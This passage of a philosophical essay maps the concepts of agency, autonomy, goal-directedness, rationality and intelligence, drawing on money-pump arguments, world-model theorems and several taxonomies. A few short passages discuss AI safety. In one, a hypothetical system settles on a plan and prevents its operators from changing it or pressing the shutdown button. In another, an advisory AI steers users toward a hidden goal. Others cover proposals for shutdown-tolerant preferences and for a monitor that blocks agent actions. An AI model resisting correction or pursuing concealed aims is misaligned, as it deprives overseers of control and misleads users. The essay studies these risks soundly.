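Anyone who expects agents to satisfy the axioms therefore needs a further argument. The usual one is that agents who violate them will lose things they care about. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the better title costs only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. She starts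 with the full professor contract, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange. She pays to become an assistant professor, then an associate professor, then a full professor again. She has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

If she knew all the offers in advance, she could see where they led and stop after the first exchange. Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works on people with foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep her full professorship, with no further offers, for $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate contract for nothing, and if she refuses that, the assistant contract for nothing. She knows that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor. So at the second offer she would be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. Her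 first choice is therefore between a full professorship less $20 and an associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship even after paying $20, so she pays for something she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

This is a good argument against circular preferences. Many writers on AI safety have gone further and claimed that theorems extend it to all the axioms, so that any agent without a utility function is liable to lose out by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. "Dutch book" arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than another in some circumstances and better in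 none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

A commenter gave a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in what it would pay to exchange. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that the absence of cycles isn't enough for a utility function. The commenter agreed, but thought it unfair to expect writers to list every assumption when they describe a theorem in English. They also agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because one must separately argue that an AI system will have goals. The remaining dispute is mostly about completeness.

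### Preferences with gaps

Someone who has no preference between two things may be indifferent or may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. Thornley tells the two apart by slightly improving one of the options. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it has an extra dollar. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

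The owner prefers the egg with the dollar (A-plus) to the egg alone (A), but can't rank the album (B) against either. She starts with A-plus. Somebody offers her B for it, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer A-plus to B. They then offer her A for B, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what she started with.

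Her preferences allow this result but don't require it. Thornley suggests a rule that prevents it, under which she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A-plus for B, the album, she may no longer take A, so she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer A-plus to the album, so by her own standards she has lost nothing.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made an agent take something she liked less. Suppose she has given up X and can now have only Y or Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so the rule forbids both options. But if she knew the offers in advance and could predict her own choices, she would have foreseen this and kept X. So for an agent with transitive strict preferences and this much foresight, the rule never conflicts with a preference.

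Gustafsson replies that when she holds the album, she has no reason to refuse A. The album is not better than A, and A-plus is no longer available, so it shouldn't matter to her that she could once have kept it. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. He adds that the rule is not new and that his book argues against it.

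With this principle, Gustafsson can build a pump that does force a loss. Suppose the owner has the egg and will get four offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, with no more offers.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg, with no more offers.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

She can't rank the egg against the album, even if either costs her a dollar or two, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the album and $1 less, and can't get her anything she prefers to the album, so if she is cautious she will accept it. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg and $2 less, rather than the egg and $1 less, and can't get her anything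 she prefers. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg she already owned.

Thornley's rule also blocks this money pump. Once she had refused to pay $1 for the egg, she would never pay $2 for it, and once she had refused the album for free, she would never pay for it. She can therefore refuse safely, and she ends up with either the egg or the album without paying anything. So the disagreement is about whether her choices may depend on the options she has already turned down.

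Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions, though. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction about what capable agents will be like. Even if he is right that the rule is irrational, an agent that follows it doesn't lose anything it cares about, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. But the agent must remember what it has turned down, or it becomes vulnerable to exploitation again.

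A company can have gaps in its preferences if two directors must both approve any change, though some critics doubt that a capable system would have gaps at all. One director might rank a factory with a tax rebate first, the same factory without the rebate second and a laboratory last, while the other ranks the laboratory first, then the factory with the rebate, then the factory without it. Both prefer having the rebate, but they disagree about the laboratory, so the company has the same gaps as the owner of the egg. Nobody can pump the company, because the first director would veto swapping the factory with the rebate for the laboratory.

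The veto can cost the company money in another way. Suppose the company has the factory without the rebate, and could exchange it for the laboratory, then exchange the laboratory for the factory with the rebate. Both directors would like the final result. But the second director would block the second exchange, so the first director blocks the first, and the company misses the rebate. Critics think losses like this will push capable agents to complete their preferences. However, the directors could avoid the loss by agreeing in advance to make both exchanges, while still disagreeing about the laboratory.

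Completeness matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* he considers someone who can't rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist. They may have no preference, or it may be indeterminate which they prefer. He argues that this difference is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

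Gaps may also be useful. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist when people try to shut them down. But a commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment of the subject, worried that such a system might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then prevent its operators from changing it. Its preferences would also permit the alternative, but the operators care about what it actually does. The same worry applies to the rule about options turned down, because after giving up A-plus, the owner of the egg behaves exactly as if she preferred the album to the egg.

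### When "it maximises something" says little

One can easily give any agent a utility function by letting utility depend on every detail of what happens. For example, the academic who paid $60 to get her own contract back was maximising utility if she most wanted to pay the dean three times. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that one can assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a policy that picks every action at random.

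The claim that someone maximises utility can be false only if the utility function is restricted. Suppose someone chooses once between each pair of three contracts, which allows 2³ = 8 patterns of choice. If utility depends only on the contract, six of these patterns fit some ranking, and the two circular ones do not. With ten contracts there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵ patterns, or about 35 trillion, but only 3,628,800 rankings. Someone choosing at random would look like a maximiser about once in 10 million times. But if the utility of a contract may also depend on what the alternative was, all 35 trillion patterns fit some utility function.

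Preferences can reasonably depend on which alternatives are available. Gustafsson describes a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but who would go mountaineering if the only alternative were staying at home. The person has a reason to treat staying at home as two different outcomes, even though these preferences look circular, because it may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson suggests counting two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. That rules out the academic's excuse, but it relies on a prior judgement about what it is rational to care about, which nobody can infer from behaviour.

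For prediction, a simpler limit is often enough: stating the utility function before looking at the behaviour. Any possible sequence of moves is consistent with the claim that a chess program maximises something, but the claim that it maximises its chance of winning excludes almost all of them.

### Irrational and bounded agents

The academic violates transitivity and the dean is taking her money, but nobody would deny that she is an agent. She considers offers, accepts them for reasons and gets what she wants at each step. Kenton and colleagues would count her as an agent too, since she would choose differently if the contracts had different consequences. So satisfying the axioms can't be a condition of agency on either account.

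If a person were completely irrational, so that their choices had no connection with anything they seemed to want or believe, an observer using Dennett's intentional stance would have no grounds for attributing wants and beliefs to them. Agency in Dennett's sense therefore requires some rationality, but much less than the axioms do. The addict who acts on a desire he rejects still counts as an agent, and so does the mover that steps away from its food one time in ten.

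One can treat the bounded rationality of real agents as a lesser degree of ideal rationality. Richens and colleagues define a bounded agent by how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a maximum failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). The definition also limits how many steps the goals may involve. They don't require the agent to satisfy the axioms of rationality, because they think current AI systems don't satisfy them.

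But the best procedure for a limited agent may be very different from the ideal one. Suppose somebody is looking for a flat, that flats are worth anything from 0 to 100 points to her with equal probability, and that each viewing uses up 2 points. If she views 20 flats and takes the best, she can expect a flat worth about 95, which leaves her with 55 after subtracting 40 for the viewings. If she takes the first flat worth at least 80, she can expect to view five flats and take one worth 90, which leaves her with 80. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for the first good-enough option "satisficing". It is second best if we ignore the points lost to viewings, but 80 is the best threshold for her once we include them.

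So whether bounded rationality is a lesser grade or a different thing depends partly on whether the standard counts the time and effort spent deciding. Counting them still leaves a problem, because working out that the threshold should be 80 also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. An agent has to stop somewhere without having calculated that it should. This may be one reason researchers still disagree about whether a tidy theory of bounded agents is possible. The company with two directors is a different case, because its gaps are not mistakes and more thinking time would not necessarily remove them.

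### A formula for intelligence

A system can satisfy all the axioms and be very stupid, because the axioms concern the consistency of preferences and not success in getting what one prefers. Intelligence is closer to the latter. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed what is probably the best-known mathematical measure of it:

intelligence of π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

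Here π is a policy and V is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. If there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A policy that earned 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other would score about 0.106. A policy that earned 0.4 and 1 would score about 0.081, although its unweighted average reward would be higher. The real sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find K in every case. K also depends on the choice of programming language.

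Legg and Hutter's measure presupposes an agent that receives rewards, so it can't settle whether something is an agent. The rock, treated as a policy of always doing nothing, scores above zero because some environments reward doing nothing. The policy doesn't have to want the rewards either, since the measure scores how well it would serve goals that somebody else has written into the environments. One could score a weather forecasting program the same way, by treating its forecasts as actions and their accuracy as the reward, but this would not make the program want to be right.

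### Agents that are not very intelligent

Agency requires little intelligence on most of the accounts discussed so far. Both Fulda and Barandiaran's team count a bacterium as an agent, but it would do badly wherever it first had to move away from its food to get round an obstacle. It reaches a few goals in a few kinds of environment, so it has very little intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

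Chai and Railton's claim that intelligence could only have evolved together with agency is compatible with this. It also leaves open whether people can build intelligence without agency, since engineers, unlike evolution, do not have to produce things that can keep themselves alive.

### Planning and predicting without goals

Some AI researchers divide agency into four components: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means to carry out a plan. A healthy adult has all four, but people often split them with others. Someone who asks a career coach for advice supplies the goal, describes the situation and carries out the plan, while the coach only plans. A doctor who examines a patient and prescribes home treatment supplies awareness of the situation and the plan. For a patient in a coma, the doctor supplies everything except the goal, which is whatever the patient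 would have wanted.

If planning is just a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action, a planner needs no goals of its own. A navigation app finds a route to any destination without wanting to go there. The app is a capable planner in one narrow domain, but the agent, if there is one, is the driver, or perhaps the driver and the app together. People can also plan for goals they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would break in.

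Like a human adviser, an artificial one might have ulterior motives, either because its developers put them there or because training for general planning also produced some goal-directedness. One way to look for them would be to adapt Kenton's test by changing the effects of the *advice* but not the user's problem. Suppose a navigation company starts earning money whenever drivers pass certain shops. If its app then begins to recommend slower routes past those shops, the program or the company that updates it is using the advice for a goal that isn't the driver's.

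The components may also be harder to separate in very capable systems. A good planner often needs to find out more before it can recommend anything, and what it needs to find out depends on the goal. A doctor, for example, would do the job less well without being able to order tests.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes building powerful AI without agency, which it defines as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. The proposed "Scientist AI" would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to assign probabilities to possible answers to questions. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do rather than to imitate or please them. It could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also check an AI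 agent's proposed actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

Predictions can change the world, so a predictor could acquire influence without anyone intending it. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose may reduce the candidate's votes. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in an imagined world where the system did not exist or had no effect. They also want a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so that the system could not do better by making events easier to predict. The need for these precautions suggests that keeping agency out of a powerful predictor would take work. Their paper is a research plan, so it describes how the separation might be possible without showing that anyone has achieved it. A predictor that blocks actions also becomes part of a larger system that does affect the world, and whether that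 system is an agent depends on what else is in it.

### What general agents must know

The separation may be more limited in the other direction. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees which state it is in and doesn't choose at random. Its goals can be sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives, such as completing either of two sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

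Suppose the agent achieves every goal up to depth n with a failure rate of at most δ, in the sense explained above. Someone who knows only what it would do for each goal can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.03 for depth 501.

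The proof gives the agent goals that force it to reveal what it expects. Suppose an agent on an icy floor tries to step right and succeeds with probability 0.7. Its goal is either to press a green button and then succeed in at most k of its next ten attempts, or to press a red button and then succeed in more than k. When k is 6, red is the best choice because the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent. When k is 7, green is the best choice because the chance of at most seven successes is 62 per cent. A perfect agent switches from red to green as k rises from 6 to 7 only if the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Using more attempts narrows this range.

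Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the estimates improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

People use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means only a set of approximately correct transition probabilities. The theorem shows that someone could recover these from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses them to plan or knows them in any richer sense. It also doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. For these, Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal whatever the value of a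 given transition probability, so no one could infer that probability from the policy.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't always see which state they are in. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose its button would always do at least half as well as possible. For agents that don't choose at random, the proof also needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

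It seems odd that the result still holds when every state looks the same to the agent, so that it learns nothing by looking around. Cifuentes explains that the goals are about the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has. In his proof, the agent only needs to reason about its first action and can then wander at random. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

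This makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests. Achieving the goals in the proof is close to answering questions about the environment's probabilities, so an agent that achieves them all must have that information. The theorem still constrains anything that can pursue whatever goal it is given, but it doesn't apply to a thermostat or to the bacterium, which pursues a few fixed goals.

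It also doesn't imply that a system with a good world model must have goals, so it is not an objection to Scientist AI. But Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. Anyone with such a model could turn it into a capable agent by adding a goal, a planner and some means of acting.

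## Proposals for mapping the concepts together

A commenter on *Concepts of agency in biology*, an online summary of a 2023 paper by Samir Okasha, thought someone should review how people relate agency to autonomy, goals, rationality and intelligence, if only to clarify the terms. Several writers have tried to fit at least some of these concepts into one scheme.

Even people who define these concepts carefully can confuse them. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as one of four properties of AI agents. But their section on autonomy describes *agency* as the capacity to act without external direction or control, so agency gets the same definition as one of its parts. They also compare seven definitions of an AI agent and find autonomy in all of them, even Russell and Norvig's, which mentions only perceiving and acting. They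 then cite the same phrase about acting on the environment as evidence that this definition includes goals. If acting already implied autonomy and goals, there would be no point in asking whether an agent could lack either.

Crook's classification in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* has a similar problem. He collected terms for aspects of agency from five disciplines and sorted them into eight dimensions. Autonomy is one of the eight, but it also appears among the terms under embodiment. He puts intentionality under goal-directedness and beliefs under a different heading, although the standard philosophical account ties beliefs closely to intentions.

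A good map would avoid circular definitions and state which concepts require which others. For every two concepts it separates, it would also give an example of something that has one but not the other. Without such an example, the two might be one property with two names.

### Okasha's four concepts

Okasha arranges four concepts of an agent from the least demanding to the most. A minimal agent is anything whose activity has a source inside it. An intelligent agent, a concept from AI, responds flexibly to its circumstances. A rational agent, a concept from economics, maximises utility. An intentional agent acts on a prior intention. The two middle concepts imply that behaviour can go right or wrong, but they don't require the agent to represent its goal mentally.

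Okasha asks which concept suits which purpose, so he doesn't assign scores. Some biologists call organisms agents to say what distinguishes them from other biological entities. Others find it a convenient way to think about evolved behaviour. He thinks the AI concept fits the first purpose best, though not perfectly, because it also applies to things that aren't organisms.

The four concepts can be ordered by how demanding they are, but a more demanding concept doesn't always include the less demanding ones. The academic with circular preferences acts on her intentions but isn't rational in the economist's sense. A machine that always picks the same option can satisfy the economist's axioms without responding flexibly to anything. A wound-up clock is a minimal agent, since its spring is inside it, although it has no goal. The ordering also gives autonomy and goal-directedness no separate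 place.

### Six traits

A list from AI safety research covers the demanding end of Okasha's range. It breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- *Self-awareness:* understanding that one is part of the world and affects it.
- *Planning:* considering many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism:* choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes.
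- *Scale:* taking account of effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- *Coherence:* being united behind a single plan.
- *Flexibility:* changing the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav has a little consequentialism, because it routes drivers around traffic jams. A bacterium would also score close to zero, since it doesn't consider plans. Groups can have these traits too, so a corporation with a divided board might score high on scale but low on coherence.

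The list separates agency from intelligence. The human visual system, for example, does very sophisticated processing but little goal-seeking. But the traits have no numerical scales, and autonomy isn't among them. The list also doesn't specify what the goals are, so a system with all six traits might never seek power if its goal were to remain under human control.

### Profiles with several dimensions

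In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses five dimensions to cover a wider range of systems. He describes levels on each dimension but assigns no numbers.

A system has the lowest level of *goal-directedness* if attributing a goal to it helps to predict its behaviour. A pocket calculator does not reach this level because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. At a higher level, a system chooses actions based on the value of their possible outcomes, instead of repeating whatever has worked before. Psychologists can test for this in animals, for example by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unattractive, and seeing whether the rat keeps pressing. If it stops, it is responding to the value of the outcome rather than acting from habit.

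*Autonomy* starts with the ability to begin acting without being prompted, which a cat has and a basic chatbot lacks. A high level of autonomy also requires learning, because designers still largely control a system whose behaviour is mostly built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's help. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have little efficacy but score highly on the other dimensions. *Planning* requires having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, and Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

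Dung keeps several dimensions because people use the concept of agency for different purposes, and he thinks no single dimension could serve them all. The ability to reflect on reasons may matter for whether a being has moral status, for instance, while autonomy and efficacy seem more relevant to whether an AI system could escape human control. A single score would also rank any two systems by agency, even though there may sometimes be no answer to which has more. On his account, one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one.

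Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do give numbers, from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (how many kinds of task a system can do). They scored four systems, including two language models that are now well out of date:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
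| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

By Dung's rule, Claude has more agency than AlphaGo or ChatGPT, and the car has more than AlphaGo. The rule doesn't settle the other three of the six possible comparisons. For example, the car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Adding up the scores would put the car ahead of Claude by 14 to 13, but this assumes that a step of efficacy is worth the same as a step of generality, and nothing in the scheme supports that.

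Even the single column for efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. Otherwise, one step up on either scale adds one point, so a program with complete control of a simulated world scores 3, the same as a robot that can make only minor changes to the physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the score as a rough guide to risk and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

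Goal complexity is harder to interpret. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it, or by the computing resources required. "Win at Go" is simple by the first measure, since the rules are short, but very demanding by the second. The second is closer to a measure of capability, so using it risks measuring intelligence and calling it goal complexity. The scheme leaves out rationality, and it deliberately doesn't require human-like mental states.

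Dung's dimensions are easier to check against the demand for examples, because he states how they are related. He thinks nothing can score above zero on the other four without goal-directedness. Otherwise the four are conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any selection of them and low on the rest. That makes 16 combinations if each is simply high or low. His own examples cover perhaps six, including the locked-in patient and the bacterium, which has basic autonomy and efficacy without planning or intentionality. None of his examples has intentionality without planning. A plausible case would be someone with severe amnesia who can weigh up reasons for what they are doing now, but can't carry out a plan that takes more than a few minutes.

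### Building up from simpler definitions

*All the Following are Distinct* (Calcagni, 2024) defines agency by combining a few simple notions. An "actor" is a computing system that communicates in a network. A "thinker" is an actor that keeps prompting itself, and a "persona" is one that evaluates what it perceives as good or bad. An agent is a persona with a policy, so agency consists of preferences and a way of choosing actions. A being with preferences but no policy is a detached observer that may dislike what it sees and do nothing about it.

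Intelligence is the capacity to perform well on a new task, by a standard such as giving acceptable answers 90 per cent of the time. Calcagni considers it independent of the other properties, since someone else can judge the answers, and so a system can do a task well whether or not it has preferences.

A commenter praised these definitions for not being circular, and they mostly aren't. They also make it easy to work out which properties require which. Calcagni uses "volition" as another name for agency and defines weak consciousness as thinking combined with preferences. Volition and weak consciousness both require preferences, so only five of the eight possible combinations of the three are allowed, and "distinct" can't mean independent. He defines creativity as intelligence at the task of making things, so it isn't even separate from intelligence.

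The weak point of Calcagni's scheme is that all of it depends on autonomy, one of the concepts that most needs explaining. He begins with systems that can "autonomously" carry out general computations, and he puts the word in quotation marks without defining it. Requiring *general* computation also excludes a simple thermostat, regardless of whether it has preferences. He leaves out rationality, except to allow preferences to be inconsistent.

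### Sorting the concepts by field

*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how six fields model agents, rather than looking for one definition. Its first example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. According to Hallgren, a control theorist would call it a minimal agent and a developmental biologist would see clear goal-directed behaviour. A cognitive scientist might deny that it is an agent because it has no mental representation of a goal. A computer scientist would see an optimisation process without true agency.

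The control theorist's model treats the mould as a network of tubes, each with a target density of living material:

change in density = α × (target − density) + β × (sum of neighbours' densities minus its own)

Here α is the strength of the feedback and β is the rate at which material spreads between tubes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a tube with density 6, a target of 10 and neighbours at 8 and 10 gains material at a rate of 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 2.6. This explains how the mould could keep to a target without a memory or a plan, but not how it finds the short route. If all the tubes have the same target, they all end up equally full. For the tubes on the short route to end up fuller than the rest, something else must already have given them higher targets.

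Fields disagree both about which systems to call agents and about how those systems behave. On Hallgren's account, the control theorist and the cognitive scientist both predict that the mould will not get better at mazes with practice, so this experiment couldn't settle their disagreement about whether to call it an agent. The dispute with the developmental biologist is about the mould's behaviour, because the biologist expects it to adapt to new challenges in ways that simple feedback would not produce.

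Hallgren also lists the features that each field's models need. Goal-directedness and limits on computation are necessary in all six fields, memory in four, and theory of mind (the ability to model others' mental states) only in cognitive science. He calls the list illustrative, and it doesn't show that one feature entails another. He labels many of the remaining entries "sufficient", which often means only that a simple version of the feature will do. "Memory" can also mean a running total of past errors in one field and the recollection of events in another. The list has no entry for autonomy, so it doesn't clarify the most confused of the five concepts.

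### Which concepts require which

None of these schemes covers all the relations between agency, autonomy, goal-directedness, rationality and intelligence. The table below shows, for each ordered pair of these properties, whether a thing with the first must also have the second. "Rationality" means satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and "intelligence" means a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure, unless the row names another definition. Many of the verdicts follow from the definitions, though the writers did not state them. The last column gives a counterexample for each row that contains a "no".

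| Does the first require the second? | Answer, and on whose definition | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Agency → autonomy | No for Ferreira; yes for Fulda, if autonomy means having one's own goals | An assistant that writes code under a developer's mandate |
| Agency → goal-directedness | Yes for Dung; no for Okasha's minimal agent | A wound-up clock |
| Agency → rationality | No for Kenton and colleagues | The academic with circular preferences |
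| Agency → intelligence | No for Fulda | A bacterium |
| Autonomy → agency | Yes for Dung; no on Bertschinger's measure | A clock that alternates between tick and tock |
| Autonomy → goal-directedness | Yes for Dung; no on Bertschinger's measure | A coin lying unseen on a table |
| Autonomy → rationality | No, if autonomy means endorsing one's own desires | The academic, if she approves of her preferences |
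| Autonomy → intelligence | No, if autonomy means self-maintenance | A bacterium |
| Goal-directedness → agency | Yes for Dung; no for Babcock and McShea | A rock falling down a well |
| Goal-directedness → autonomy | No, if autonomy means having one's own goals, as Fulda requires of agents | A guided missile |
| Goal-directedness → rationality | No for MacDermott and colleagues | Something that steps towards its food nine times in ten |
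| Goal-directedness → intelligence | No for MacDermott and colleagues | A thermostat |
| Rationality → agency | No for Calcagni | An observer with consistent preferences who cannot act on them |
| Rationality → autonomy | No, if autonomy means having one's own goals | A program that maximises its chance of winning at chess because its designers chose that goal |
| Rationality → goal-directedness | No on the axioms | Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes |
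| Rationality → intelligence | No on the axioms | A beginner who always prefers winning and always loses |
| Intelligence → agency | No for Calcagni, on his own definition of intelligence | A program that forecasts the weather well and wants nothing |
| Intelligence → autonomy | No for Dung, if intelligence means skill at many tasks | A capable language model that waits for a prompt |
| Intelligence → goal-directedness | No for Calcagni, on his own definition of intelligence | A route planner with no destination of its own |
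| Intelligence → rationality | No, short of a perfect score | A brilliant academic with circular preferences |

All the disagreements in the table are about agency, autonomy and goal-directedness. Rationality and intelligence can occur without each other. They can also occur without those three properties, and vice versa, although Dennett's intentional stance requires an agent to be somewhat rational.

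Some of the positive answers are true by definition. The biologists whom *Biological agency* criticises define agency as goal-directed, self-determining activity, so for them every agent is autonomous in some sense. Dung counts something as an agent if and only if it is at least minimally goal-directed. Minimal agency and minimal goal-directedness are therefore the same property in his account, and his other four dimensions describe what kind of agent something is.

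Readers can combine answers from different rows only if the definitions match. Dung counts anything goal-directed as an agent, and Babcock and McShea count a falling rock as goal-directed. Combining these claims would make the rock an agent, which neither side accepts. Dung would not attribute a goal to something that physics already predicts perfectly well, and Babcock and McShea require an agent to direct itself from within.

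### Whether a list of dimensions assumes the concept

Someone who lists the dimensions of agency must already have some idea of what agency is, or they couldn't explain why they included planning but not weight. Critics can therefore object that a profile based on those dimensions relies on the concept it was supposed to clarify.

Dung defends his choice by its usefulness and notes that earlier researchers had linked each of his dimensions to agency. With the second point he partly concedes the objection, because it means his list depends on existing usage. But such dependence is normal in explication, and people could use the thermoscope to correct the sense of touch even though it had depended on touch. A list's circularity is damaging only if scoring a system on its dimensions requires first deciding whether the system is an agent.

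Most of Dung's dimensions pass this test. An experimenter with no opinion about agency can find out whether a rat stops pressing the lever. Dung's treatment of a robot that moves at random is less satisfactory. The robot starts moving by itself and affects the world without help, and he accepts that, strictly speaking, it behaves autonomously and efficaciously. But he gives it zero for both, because he thinks real independence requires goals of one's own. It would be simpler to give the robot credit for both and say that it isn't an agent because it has no goal. The scores could then be used as evidence in judging whether something is an agent, because they wouldn't depend on that judgement.

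Different lists can also make the same system look very different. Crook scores a program that recommends videos high on goal-directedness and structural coherence (how well its parts work together), fairly high on learning, and moderate to high on flexibility. It scores lower on autonomy and on coordinating its actions over time, and very low on embodiment and on reflecting about its goals. So it is reasonably strong on four of the eight dimensions. On Dung's list it would probably be strong only on goal-directedness, with a little planning, because he has no separate dimensions for structural coherence or flexibility and treats learning as part of autonomy. The number of dimensions on which a system does well therefore depends partly on how finely the list's author divided up its strengths.

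Predictions could give researchers a better reason to choose one list of features over another. Crook argues that people recognise agents mainly by their bodies, self-started movement, visible goals and consistency over time. Other features, such as learning and flexibility, make an agent hard to deal with but are not visible on the surface. A recommender system has plenty of these less visible features and little of what people use to recognise agents, so he predicts that people will be less wary of it than they should be when its aims conflict with theirs. He suggests this helps explain how people become addicted to such services.

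An experimenter could test part of this by giving the same recommender a face and a voice and seeing whether people become more careful about following its suggestions. If they did, that would be a reason to score embodiment separately from learning, and no one would first have to decide whether the recommender is an agent.

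## Building categories up from measurable processes

Researchers could go further than testing one recommender. They could measure what many systems do without using the word "agent", see which measurements correlate, and only then name the clusters. One cluster might match the everyday concept of agency, or none might. Gray and colleagues did a similar analysis of people's opinions when they derived Agency and Experience from survey answers, but this approach would analyse the systems themselves.

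The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some variables and record how they change over time.
2. Look for boundaries, meaning groups of variables that interact with everything else through only a few of their members.
3. For each group, measure how much it remembers, how well it predicts its surroundings and how much it can influence them.
4. Compare many such groups and look for measurements that are high or low together.

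Researchers have worked mostly on boundaries and on individual measurements. Nobody seems to have carried out the last step on a wide range of systems.

### Markov blankets

The usual tool for finding boundaries is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Write Z for the inside, S for the outside and B for the blanket. Then

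P(Z | B, S) = P(Z | B)

so someone who knows B learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Strictly, a blanket is the smallest set with this property.

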